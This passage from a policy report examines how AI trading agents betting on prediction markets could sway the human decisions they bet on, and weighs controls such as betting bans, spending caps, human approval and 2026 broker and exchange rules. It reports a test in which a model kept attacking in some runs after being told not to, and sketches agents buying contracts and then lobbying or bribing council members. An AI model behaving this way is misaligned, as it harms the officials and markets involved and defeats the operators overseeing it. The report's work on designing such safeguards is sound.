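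In one possible design, a research agent talks to people without knowing what the operator has bet on, and passes only a probability to a second agent that trades. The operator would also have to avoid rewarding the research agent for making events more predictable. The trading agent could still influence a decision by moving a published price.

A ban on agents betting on the decisions of people they deal with must also stop them from dealing with people whose decisions they have already bet on. Otherwise, an agent could buy contracts that pay out if a council approves a proposal, then start advising the council. For an assistant with hundreds of millions of users, the ban would rule out so many contracts that its operator might do better not to trade at all.

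If an agent disclosed its bet, a council member could discount its arguments, but the evidence that people do this is mixed. In the book-shopping experiment described earlier, a "Sponsored" label did little to reduce the AI's influence. An official might react more strongly to learning that the sender had bet on their vote.

Spending caps would not stop persuasion and would stop only some bribes. In Dal Bó's example, capturing the council costs $5, which almost any cap would allow. But the scheme also requires members to believe a much larger promise, and they would have good reason to doubt it if they knew the agent's wallet had a $100 cap. A list of approved recipients would be stricter, because it could allow payments to a data supplier and block payments to council members.

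Human approval works only if the person approving has the right information. An email praising the stadium looks harmless unless the operator can also see that the agent holds 5,000 contracts that pay out if the stadium is approved. If an agent wrote to five members in each of 100 cities, the operator would have 500 emails to review and might soon approve them unread.

### Enforcing the limits

An operator can't safely rely on telling the agent to follow these rules. In the UK AI Security Institute's follow-up experiment, Mythos 5 still attacked in 12% of runs after being explicitly told not to. Amazon says its payment system for agents enforces spending limits outside the model because a model might mistake a response for permission to spend, or repeat a payment after an unexpected retry.

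The institute's experiment tested a written instruction, not a technical barrier. No published test seems to have given a trading agent a way to reach the people whose decisions it bets on, imposed one of these limits, and measured whether the agent interfered less.

### What companies required in 2026

The controls available in 2026 mainly protect the operator's money. On 27 May, the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents. Robinhood (2026) presented the service as a way for agents to manage investments and spending, so one agent may be able to do both.

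According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an agent can trade only from a dedicated account but can read the customer's positions and transactions in all their Robinhood accounts. Customers can let it trade without their approval. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* describes approval of each trade as the default, but Finder reported that this feature was still rolling out after the launch.

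Robinhood makes customers responsible for the trades made by the outside agents they connect, and says it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" those agents. Its approval setting covers only trades, so it would not stop an agent from emailing a council member through another service. Robinhood first let agents trade shares and later added options and cryptocurrency. LeoDex's *Robinhood launches AI agentic trading beta with autonomous account management* reports that Robinhood also plans to add prediction markets.

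Coinbase and Kraken offer finer controls. Coinbase lets operators cap spending. Kraken has separate permissions for trades and withdrawals, which comes closer to separating trading from payment. Operators choose these settings themselves, so a dishonest operator can make them loose.

FINRA, which regulates US brokers, warned in its 2026 supervisory report that poorly tuned reward functions could lead AI agents to harm investors or markets, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. The FINRA report recommends that brokers build in safeguards, track what agents do and work out where people need to oversee them.

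Prediction markets mostly apply their ordinary trading rules to agents. Kalshi's developer agreement requires anyone who connects software to the exchange to be a member and follow its rulebook. Members are responsible for all activity under their login, including activity by third parties.

In March 2026 Polymarket barred users from betting on outcomes they are in a position to influence, as Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026) reports. The rule covers its international and US exchanges. The same day, Kalshi announced its own measures against insider trading and manipulation in politics and sport, according to Venable's *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026).

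Polymarket's rule addresses outcome manipulation more directly than a spending cap does, but its scope is unclear. A council member is clearly in a position to influence the council's vote. An agent that can email the member might be too, and the rule would then keep almost any agent with a messaging account out of markets on human decisions. If the rule covers only insiders, an agent could buy contracts first and then look for someone to persuade.
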